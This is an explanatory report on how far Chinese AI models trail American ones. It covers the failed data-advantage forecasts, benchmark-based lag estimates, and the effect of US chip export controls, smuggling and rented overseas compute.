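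People can cite a short lead in support of opposite policies. Sullivan was in office when the United States imposed its main controls on chip exports in 2022, so when he credits the lead to chips, he also defends his own record. Huang sees a short lead as a reason to sell American technology more widely. We therefore can't predict from someone's position on export controls whether they will estimate a long or short lead.

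Developers have cited the size of the American lead in arguments about regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the lead was not wide and was narrowing, and in the same submission asked for relief from state AI laws and the freedom to train on copyrighted material. By September 2026, however, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had both called for pacing the development of frontier AI, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Those calls suggest that avoiding regulation was not the companies' only aim, although rules that slow everyone can also protect the leader.

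Hassabis had a commercial reason to play down DeepSeek, which competes with Google. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 he suggested, without giving specifics, that DeepSeek had relied on some Western models for distillation. He also has interests in regulation, and in July 2026 he proposed a watchdog that the AI industry would fund and the US government would oversee, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026).

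Statements that go against a speaker's interests deserve more weight. Schmidt had worked hard to keep AI chips out of China, and in May 2026 he admitted that the policy was starting to fail. Tang warned of a widening gap the same week his company began selling shares in Hong Kong, when investors would have preferred to hear that it was narrowing. But the founder of a Chinese AI company can gain from appearing to be behind if it brings more state support or better access to chips.

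### How China can be both "months behind" and "winning"

"Months behind" describes a country's position now, while "winning" is a prediction and may be about something other than having the best model. In a single October 2026 speech, Schmidt put China about six months behind but also predicted that most countries would end up using Chinese models, because they cost little and China puts AI to use quickly. Huang's "race" was also partly about customers, since he said America had to win by "winning developers worldwide". Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told the December hearing that there would be a winner in the race "to control machine intelligence", which is closer to a race to AGI.

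Even when two people mean the same race, one may be thinking about who is ahead now and the other about who is improving faster. In a hypothetical example, American models score 100 on an open-ended scale and gain 2 points a month, while Chinese models score 88 and gain 3. China is six months behind, because American models scored 88 six months ago. If both countries keep up their pace, China will catch up in a year, when both score 124.

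Who reaches AGI first then depends on how far away it is. If AGI takes 120 points, the United States gets there in 10 months and China about three weeks later. If it takes 130, China gets there in 14 months and the United States in 15. Two people who agree that China is six months behind today can therefore expect different winners, with the one who expects AGI sooner favoring the United States.

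## Why was China's data once expected to put it ahead?

In the late 2010s, many people expected China to overtake the United States in AI because it had more data. The best known was Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China whose fund invested in AI start-ups in both countries. In September 2018 he predicted that China would take the lead in five years, according to The Register's *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig* (2018). Five years later, American companies were well ahead in language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Data helped Chinese companies in some fields, especially facial recognition, but most of China's data was the wrong kind for building general AI.

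### Lee's argument

A machine-learning system learns from examples, and its predictions usually improve as it gets more of them. Lee argued that Chinese companies would have far more examples than American ones. China had over 800 million internet users, who did much of their daily business by phone. *China's oceans of everyday data* (Coyne, 2020) describes how Tencent's app WeChat combined messaging with payments, maps, games and online dating. In a December 2017 paper, Lee and the analyst Paul Triolo wrote that Chinese people used phones to pay for goods 50 times as much as Americans, ordered food delivery 10 times as much, and used shared bicycles 300 times as much. Axios' *New paper* (2017) reported that they called the resulting data advantage "insurmountable".

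Lee also thought companies could collect data more easily in China. He said in McKinsey Global Institute's *Kai-Fu Lee’s perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence* that most users there would trade some privacy for convenience, and that the government preferred to release new technology first and fix problems later. The state also had its own data, including video from street cameras, which it shared with companies that worked for it.

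More data would lead to better products, which would attract more users, who would supply more data. Lee expected this loop to help China even in robots and driverless vehicles, where he thought the United States clearly had better technology. He gave the two countries even odds of winning that field.

The United States had better researchers, but Lee thought this mattered less than it used to. In his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), he argued that AI had moved from an "Age of Discovery" to an "Age of Implementation", in which competent engineers with plenty of data could beat brilliant scientists. He therefore expected China to lead within a decade, according to *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Chandler, 2018). In a passage quoted by SuperSummary, *AI Superpowers* lists data, entrepreneurs, scientists and supportive policy as what an AI superpower needs. The list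 leaves out computing power, which Lee had included in a similar list a year earlier in *This is why China has the edge in Artificial Intelligence*.

Lee summed up the argument by comparing data to oil and China to Saudi Arabia. *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (Gao and Wu, 2018) reported that he used the comparison at a forum in September 2018, where he predicted only that China would catch up with the United States in five years.

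The Chinese government took a more balanced view. In its 2017 AI development plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, it listed "massive data resources" as one part of the country's "unique advantage", along with growing technical ability, huge demand and an open market. But it also admitted that China lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

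### Evidence from facial recognition

The best evidence for Lee's argument comes from Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examined what happened after these companies won contracts from the police and other security agencies. Such contracts can give a company access to large amounts of data. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

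A police contract also brings money, prestige and political connections, so the economists compared companies that had all won one. For 387 companies, the first contract came from an area with more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and for another 532 it came from an area with fewer. The economists then counted the software products each company registered with the government before and after its contract.

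Three years after the contract, the companies with access to more data had released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9), an increase of 20.2% over the pre-contract level. They had also released 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 51.9%. The two groups had not differed significantly before their contracts. The result held when the economists excluded contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, and when they excluded companies working for governments in their home provinces, where connections might have mattered most.

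The extra data had a moderate effect, smaller than the effect of winning a contract at all. After allowing for general trends, companies in areas with fewer cameras released about 5.8 more commercial products in the three years after their contracts. For companies that received more data, the increase was about a third larger.

Yang suggested in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) that the companies could use the same algorithm for government and commercial products. Software trained on police video can recognise returning customers in a shop, because both tasks require matching faces. This falls far short of supporting Lee's argument. The study compares Chinese companies with each other, so it doesn't show whether they gained on American ones, and it covers data and products for only one kind of task.

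### Early doubts

*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) tested whether data could make up for China's weaknesses elsewhere. Its index combined countries' shares of the world total in hardware, data, research and commercial AI. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33, with China ahead only in data. The two countries would tie only if data counted more than four times as much as each of the other three inputs.

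Ding also doubted that the advantage would last. A new Chinese data-protection law could end the relatively loose privacy rules. China's closed internet kept foreign companies away from Chinese data, but it could also leave Chinese companies without access to other countries' data if those countries pooled it. One projection put China's share of the world's data at 30% by 2030, which would leave 70% elsewhere.

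A year later Matt Sheehan, in MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), argued that it was a mistake to treat data as a single quantity. He divided it into five dimensions and found that each country led in two:

| Dimension | Ahead in 2019 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Neither | Chinese companies could grow faster at home, but American ones had more users worldwide (Facebook 2.3 billion, WeChat 1.1 billion) |
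| Depth | China | Phones recorded more of each person's life, such as meals, trips and appointments |
| Quality | United States | Records were more accurate, and more of them were in a usable digital form |
| Diversity | United States | Google and Facebook had users of many nationalities and languages |
| Access | China | City governments gave companies data from cameras in public places |

Lee agreed about data quality, telling McKinsey Global Institute that most Chinese business data was not yet fully digitised or organised. He said the United States would probably lead in business uses of AI for five years or more.

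Other researchers doubted that data collected for one purpose would be useful for another. Jason Matheny, then director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that data was not "a general-purpose resource", according to CSET's *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China*. *The Geopolitics of Data* explains that commercial data, for example, is often useless for military AI. But the idea of a Chinese data advantage remained influential. In November 2021, a commentary published by the think tank CNAS still complained of a "blind spot" in Washington about the importance of big data to Beijing.

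### Why the prediction failed

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text, so their developers needed text rather than records of payments or bicycle trips. They could gather huge amounts of it from public web pages, books and computer code. Much of it was in English. OpenAI reported that English made up 93% of the words in the training data for GPT-3 (2020).

American models could work in Chinese despite a shortage of Chinese text, because models can apply what they learn in one language to another. OpenAI said GPT-4 did remarkably well on Chinese tasks although its training data contained little Chinese, according to *The Sino-American tech race*. The Chinese company Baidu trained its ERNIE model on a lot of English text. The same article listed data, hardware and expertise among China's shortages. To help developers, Beijing's local authorities promised to release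 15,880 data sets from 115 state-affiliated organisations.

China's records of everyday behaviour couldn't fill the gap. A model can learn from payment records what a customer is likely to buy next, but not how to write a program or explain a contract.

Compute also limits how much data a developer can use. Researchers study this with scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's errors fall as it gets more parameters, data and compute. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that, for a given amount of compute, developers got the best results with roughly 20 tokens of training data per parameter. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so at that ratio

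compute ≈ 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens².

A developer with ten times as much data would therefore need a hundred times as much compute to make the best use of it. Without the extra compute, the developer would have to ignore most of the data or train a smaller model on it. More data can't make up for a lack of chips, but it can still help by letting developers pick the best examples. Many developers also now use more than 20 tokens per parameter to get small models that are cheap to run.

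China was short of exactly those chips, and its companies still control only around 10% of the world's AI compute, according to Foreign Affairs.

By 2023, when Lee's five years were up, Chinese researchers believed their country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones, according to *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023). The article identified 17 Chinese models trained on Nvidia chips and only three trained on Chinese-made ones. It also found that Chinese developers relied heavily on research published abroad.

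China's rules for language models were stricter than America's, although Lee had expected looser rules to help China. A draft regulation from April 2023 would have made developers verify that their training material was true and accurate, which is very hard for text collected from the web. Censorship also made it harder to release a useful chatbot. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models weren't even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine might suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

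### Robots, factories and AI agents

Robotics has revived the data argument, because robots need data that developers can't simply download. A robot has to learn how hard to grip an object and what to do when it slips, and it can learn little of this from text. Companies can collect this data by running robots or having people steer them. China's strength in manufacturing could therefore start the loop that Lee described, in which more robots in factories produce more data, which leads to better robots and more sales.

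This is a better argument than the one about payments, because the data suits the task. But the evidence for it isn't yet as good as Beraja and colleagues' study of facial recognition. Sheehan's dimensions also suggest that the number of robots is a poor measure of useful data. A robot arm that makes the same weld a million times produces a lot of data with almost no diversity. Factory owners may refuse to share their records with the robot's maker, and data from one type of robot hand may not work well for another.

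Developers may also find ways to need less data from real robots. Sheehan gave the example of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by generating its own data in simulation. If that approach works well for robots, compute will again matter more than the number of machines in factories. A Chinese lead in robotics would also count towards AGI only under a definition that includes physical skill.

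AI agents are another possible source of valuable data. A record of an agent's work can include the user's instructions, the agent's mistakes and the user's corrections, all of which could help train the next model. China's open-weight models are popular with software developers, but when an American company runs one on its own servers, the model's maker doesn't automatically receive any record of the work. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so requests to those models pass through their own systems or those of their cloud partners, although contracts and privacy rules limit what the two companies can use for training.

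The Chinese government is still trying to get more value from data. It has formally designated data a "factor of production", a policy discussed on the Trivium China Podcast. China was the first country to create official data markets, and it lets companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets, according to DataGovHub's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy*. These measures might help a robot maker buy records from factories, but they would probably do less for a language-model developer, who can already get large amounts of text from the public web.

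### Forecasting from one input

Lee's forecast relied on AI continuing to work much as it did in 2018. He said that the last major breakthrough, deep learning, was nine years old, and that the United States would struggle to keep its lead without another, according to Stanford Engineering's *Who Is Winning the Artificial Intelligence Race?*. But researchers at Google had already published the transformer, the design behind most later language models, in June 2017. Few people could have known in 2018 how important it would become, but a forecaster could still have asked how a breakthrough would change the value of China's data. Sheehan did so in 2019, warning that methods needing less user data would make advanced chips and research talent more valuable.

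Lee also assumed that plenty of data could make up for a shortage of other inputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that country A has 5 units of data and 1 of compute, while country B has 2 of data and 3 of compute. If we add the units, A leads 6 to 5. But if each unit of data needs a unit of compute to be useful, A can use only 1 unit of data and B can use 2, so B is ahead. Ding's index adds the inputs, so even his sceptical test may have given China too much credit for its data.

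A forecast based only on America's larger share of compute could go wrong in the same way. Compute is a better guide than user data was, because developers can use the same chips for many tasks and scaling laws describe how much additional compute improves language models. But more efficient Chinese methods could shrink the American advantage.

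## How far behind are Chinese models today?

In December 2026, the best Chinese model was about three months behind the best American ones on a broad index of AI tests. Other measurements from 2026 range from two to ten months. The longer lags are mostly in cybersecurity, long and difficult tasks, and tests whose questions developers haven't seen.

### Measuring a lag in months

Researchers measure the lag by finding the first American model that scored at least as high as a given Chinese model and counting the time between the two releases. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in December 2026. He used the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare old and new models.

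Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out. Measured on 3 December, the lag was 93 days, because it grows daily until someone releases a stronger open-weight model.

The top American model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The 93 days measure how long ago an American company had a model as good as Kimi, not how long Chinese companies will take to reach 368.

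Epoch AI repeated the calculation for every day since 2023, using an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. It found that Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The longest gap came after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it lasted until a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024. Around the end of 2025, when Epoch made the estimate, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, so the gap was about 8 months.

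A small error in a model's score can change the estimated gap by many months. Epoch gave Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, a score of 145.3, with an uncertainty range of 139.8 to 153.2. The low end would place it below OpenAI's o3-mini, released eight months earlier, and the high end would place it above GPT-5.2, released more than two months later.

Another way to measure the lag is to compare the length of tasks that models can complete. The research group METR estimates how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was about 54 minutes. This is similar to its estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so the lag was a little over eight months.

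According to scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the length of software task that AI models can handle doubles about every four months. At that pace,

lag in months ≈ 4 × log₂(US task length ÷ Chinese task length).

If the best American model could handle 16-hour tasks and the best Chinese one four-hour tasks, China would be two doublings, or eight months, behind.

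### US government tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of Chinese models. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier. These are its scores on six of the nine benchmarks, next to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
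| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition maths | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 74% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench (hidden) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (mostly hidden) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% |

DeepSeek's model came close to GPT-5.5 on the first three but was more than 30 points behind on the others. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and few outsiders are likely to have seen this set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so DeepSeek is very unlikely to have trained on either. But the hacking benchmark is public and shows the widest gap, so secrecy can't fully explain why DeepSeek's model scored so much lower on these tests.

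CAISI combines the results with item response theory, a method from exam design. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

It reports ability on a scale where 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14 (10^(460 ÷ 400)), so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. The eight-month figure comes from comparing DeepSeek's model with GPT-5, the American model from August 2025 that performed most like it.

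Other Chinese models have been similarly uneven. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model scored 93.1% on one maths test, above GPT-5's 91.8%, but solved only 40% of the tasks on a hacking test where GPT-5 solved 73.5%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, performed at the level of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. In cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

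In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3, including a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven.

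CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in showing an American lead. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results in September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying they made clear that "American AI dominates". For the 2026 evaluation, however, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores, so it is less likely that CAISI chose tests to make the model look bad.

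### Why the same model can be two or eight months behind

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 led to the headline Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The model had beaten the best American ones in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Raschka's broader index put it 95 days behind when its weights came out. Estimates for two other Chinese models vary even more:

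| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | About 2 months | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, cybersecurity | About 7 months | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | About 8 months | About 6 months |

The Intelligence Index figures come from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* For the AISI row, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a range of four to seven months for the two models. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) gives the exact figure for GLM-5.2.

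Developers choose which results to publish and usually choose flattering ones. SPAR Research compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same models and found that the developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average. The difference was about the same for American and Chinese companies. Self-reported scores therefore exaggerate how good models are, but they don't necessarily make the gap between the countries look smaller.

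Training aimed at benchmarks is more likely to distort the gap. A developer can train on questions very similar to those in a public test, which raises the score more than it improves the model's other work. In *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, gleech suggests that Chinese models may do worse than American ones on unfamiliar tests, and gives the example of 01.AI's Yi, whose score fell by about 8 points on new questions.

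Private benchmarks offer some support for this. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models were about four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The private benchmarks may also be harder or cover different skills, so we can't attribute the whole difference to training aimed at benchmarks.

Saturated tests, which the best models have almost mastered, make lags look too short. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between DeepSeek's 97% and GPT-5.5's 100% is one problem. Stanford's 2025 AI Index reported that the American lead on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, shrank from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later, and on HumanEval, a programming test, from 31.6 points to 3.7. Chinese models did improve a lot that year, but these tests had little room left to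 show an American lead. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* deals with this by dividing the years since 2022 into eras and using different benchmarks for each.

A test that is too hard can't measure a gap either. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every model tested by the end of 2025 scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyberattacks, so the test showed no gap between them. Closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026 and Kimi K3 solved its first that summer, a lag of several months.

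The wording of the instructions can also affect test scores. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 on maths, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. That is more than the difference between most of the leading models on those tests.

### Three months or six to seven?

Two estimates from late 2026 seem to disagree. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

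The main difference is that Raschka used a broad index, while Barry looked only at cybersecurity. Chinese models may lag further in cybersecurity because it requires many correct steps in a row. Distillation could also contribute, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. Long lags also occur outside cybersecurity. In September, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

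The lag also varies within cybersecurity. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. But on ExploitBench, where the model has to build a working attack, GLM-5.3 got 54.4% and Mythos 5 got 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

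The two estimates also cover different models. Epoch published Barry's analysis on 16 October, a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro became available. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the lag as how long ago closed models had the same score, so the six to seven months may include time since that announcement.

### Release dates, open weights and cost

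The choice of release date can change the measured gap by weeks. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot made the model available to customers through its own servers on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights. Counting from 23 October, the model was 52 days behind instead of 64.

American release dates can be just as unclear. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking skills (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June. A Chinese model that matched both would be about two months further behind if the gap were measured from Mythos Preview rather than Fable 5. None of these estimates includes models that companies have kept entirely internal.

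Several of the estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons usually give similar results, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But some Chinese models, such as Qwen3-Max, are closed, and some American ones are open. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, about six months behind the frontier and Kimi about three months behind, so China leads the United States by about three months in open-weight models.

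Cost can also change how far behind a model looks. 송 (2026), in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 per task, compared with about $5.90 for Claude Opus 5.5, though it was slower and gave longer answers. A customer with a fixed budget might find almost no lag. In September 2025, though, CAISI found that an American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best one and cost 35% less to use. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. The best model at any price matters more for who will reach AGI first, since a developer close to AGI would probably accept a high cost per task.

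### Has the gap narrowed?

Most measures show that the gap has narrowed since 2024, but they disagree about what has happened since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, Chinese models | 14 months (May 2024) | About 8 months (end of 2025) | Narrower |
| Epoch AI's index, open-weight models | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (May 2026) | Slightly wider |
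| Intelligence Index, open-weight models | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 3.4 months (June 2026) | Narrower |
| Progress Index, Chinese models at release | 130 days (R1, January 2025) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) | Narrower |
| 17 public and private benchmarks, open-weight models | Smallest around January 2025 | 4–6 months public, 8–10 private (2026) | Wider |
| AISI, cybersecurity, open-weight models | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (July 2026) | Narrower |
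| CAISI, all subjects | About 8 months (April 2026) | About 6 months (June 2026) | Narrower |

CAISI's two results are too close together to show a trend, and METR's single figure can't show one either. The score gaps Stanford reported narrowed sharply during 2024, but partly because the tests were saturated.

By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 64 days behind, is barely an improvement for open-weight models, but it is a large one for Chinese models, because R1 was 130 days behind.

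The gap can also change quickly between releases. On 23 October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, 3 points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models in the meantime. Part of the change may also come from the index, since Artificial Analysis uses different tests in different versions.

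## How much delay do US export controls cause?

Export controls probably account for a few months of China's lag behind the United States, though nobody can measure this directly. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, partly because of limits on chip sales. But AI improves so quickly that even a large gap in compute produces a fairly short lead. Smuggling and rented data centres abroad have also weakened the controls.

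### How the controls have changed

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The limits depended on how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for China, which calculated about as fast as the banned A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers bought about 238,000 of these chips before BIS restricted them in October 2023.

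Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's calculating speed but moves data to and from memory quickly, so it is weak for training but good for running finished models. China bought about 1.5 million of them. In December 2024 the United States also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need. This restriction mainly affected China's own chipmakers.

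In April 2025, the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China, which stopped sales. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, so sales did not resume.

On 8 December 2025, the administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever approved for China, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The licensing rule that followed in January required an outside laboratory to test every shipment (Federal Register, 2026). Technopolis News reported that Nvidia had to send the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff (*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

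Nvidia shipped no H200s to China for months because US and Chinese rules conflicted. Washington required Chinese customers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Later in 2026, the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

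Nvidia eventually sold China $2.4 billion worth of these chips in one quarter, but in November it said it had stopped shipping them (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that was about 80,000 chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had argued that what mattered was whether China got a few hundred thousand such chips or several million. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve the dispute over AI chips (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

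### China's share of AI compute

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives the lowest estimate. It found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025 and that their share had fallen over time. Epoch's other estimate, of about 10%, counts chips by location instead of ownership. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets about 11% from Epoch's ownership data by measuring electrical power instead of computing speed. This figure is probably higher because China's chips use more electricity for the same work.

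ChinaTalk's estimate is the highest because it includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. It adds up four sources, measured in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used remotely abroad | 1.03 million | 0.6–1.8 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 million | 0.56–1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 0.46 million | 0.40–0.57 million |
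| Smuggled chips | 0.45 million | 0.19–1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers have sold worldwide. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the total from the compute needed to train and run China's models, and also got roughly 2.8 million. On these figures, Chinese developers get about half their compute by smuggling chips or using them abroad, and about a sixth from legal imports.

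### Smuggling

CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but the number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute, not counting chips abroad.

Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips by averaging two calculations. The first started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say have gone missing. About half of these come from a single case, in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch then adjusted for allegations that might be false and for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in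 China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles, which gave 700,000.

The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of it, which is hardly more than a guess. Trade records suggest that the amount is large, though. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

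### Data centres abroad

Chinese technology companies have rented computing power abroad from firms such as Megaspeed, which filled data centres across Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. One reader objected that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were probably the bigger obstacle. This objection has merit, because a training run inside one data centre depends little on the connection to China.

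The United States has now begun to restrict this. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November also covers renting. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to only about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

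The rule's effect depends on how strictly BIS applies it, and BIS may be reluctant to apply it strictly. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. McGuire, a former State Department official, said this showed that the Commerce Department, BIS's parent agency, had resisted the rule "to the bitter end".

### From a compute gap to a lag

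Suppose that the United States has R times as much compute as China and that both countries use equally good algorithms. China's effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows g-fold each year, so after L years it is g^L times as large. China reaches today's American level when g^L = R. Taking logarithms gives

lag in years = ln R ÷ ln g.

With invented values of R = 8 and g = 12, the lag is 2.08 ÷ 2.48 = 0.84 years, or about 10 months. If R is 4, the lag is about 7 months.

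The lag is short because effective compute that grows 12-fold a year doubles about every 3.3 months. Halving China's compute therefore sets it back only about 3.3 months. The United States would need 12³, or 1,728, times as much compute as China for a three-year lead.

The result depends heavily on g. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, so g = 12 requires algorithmic efficiency to improve about 3.6-fold a year as well. If algorithms stopped improving and compute kept growing at the same rate, an eightfold gap would mean a lag of 21 months instead of 10.

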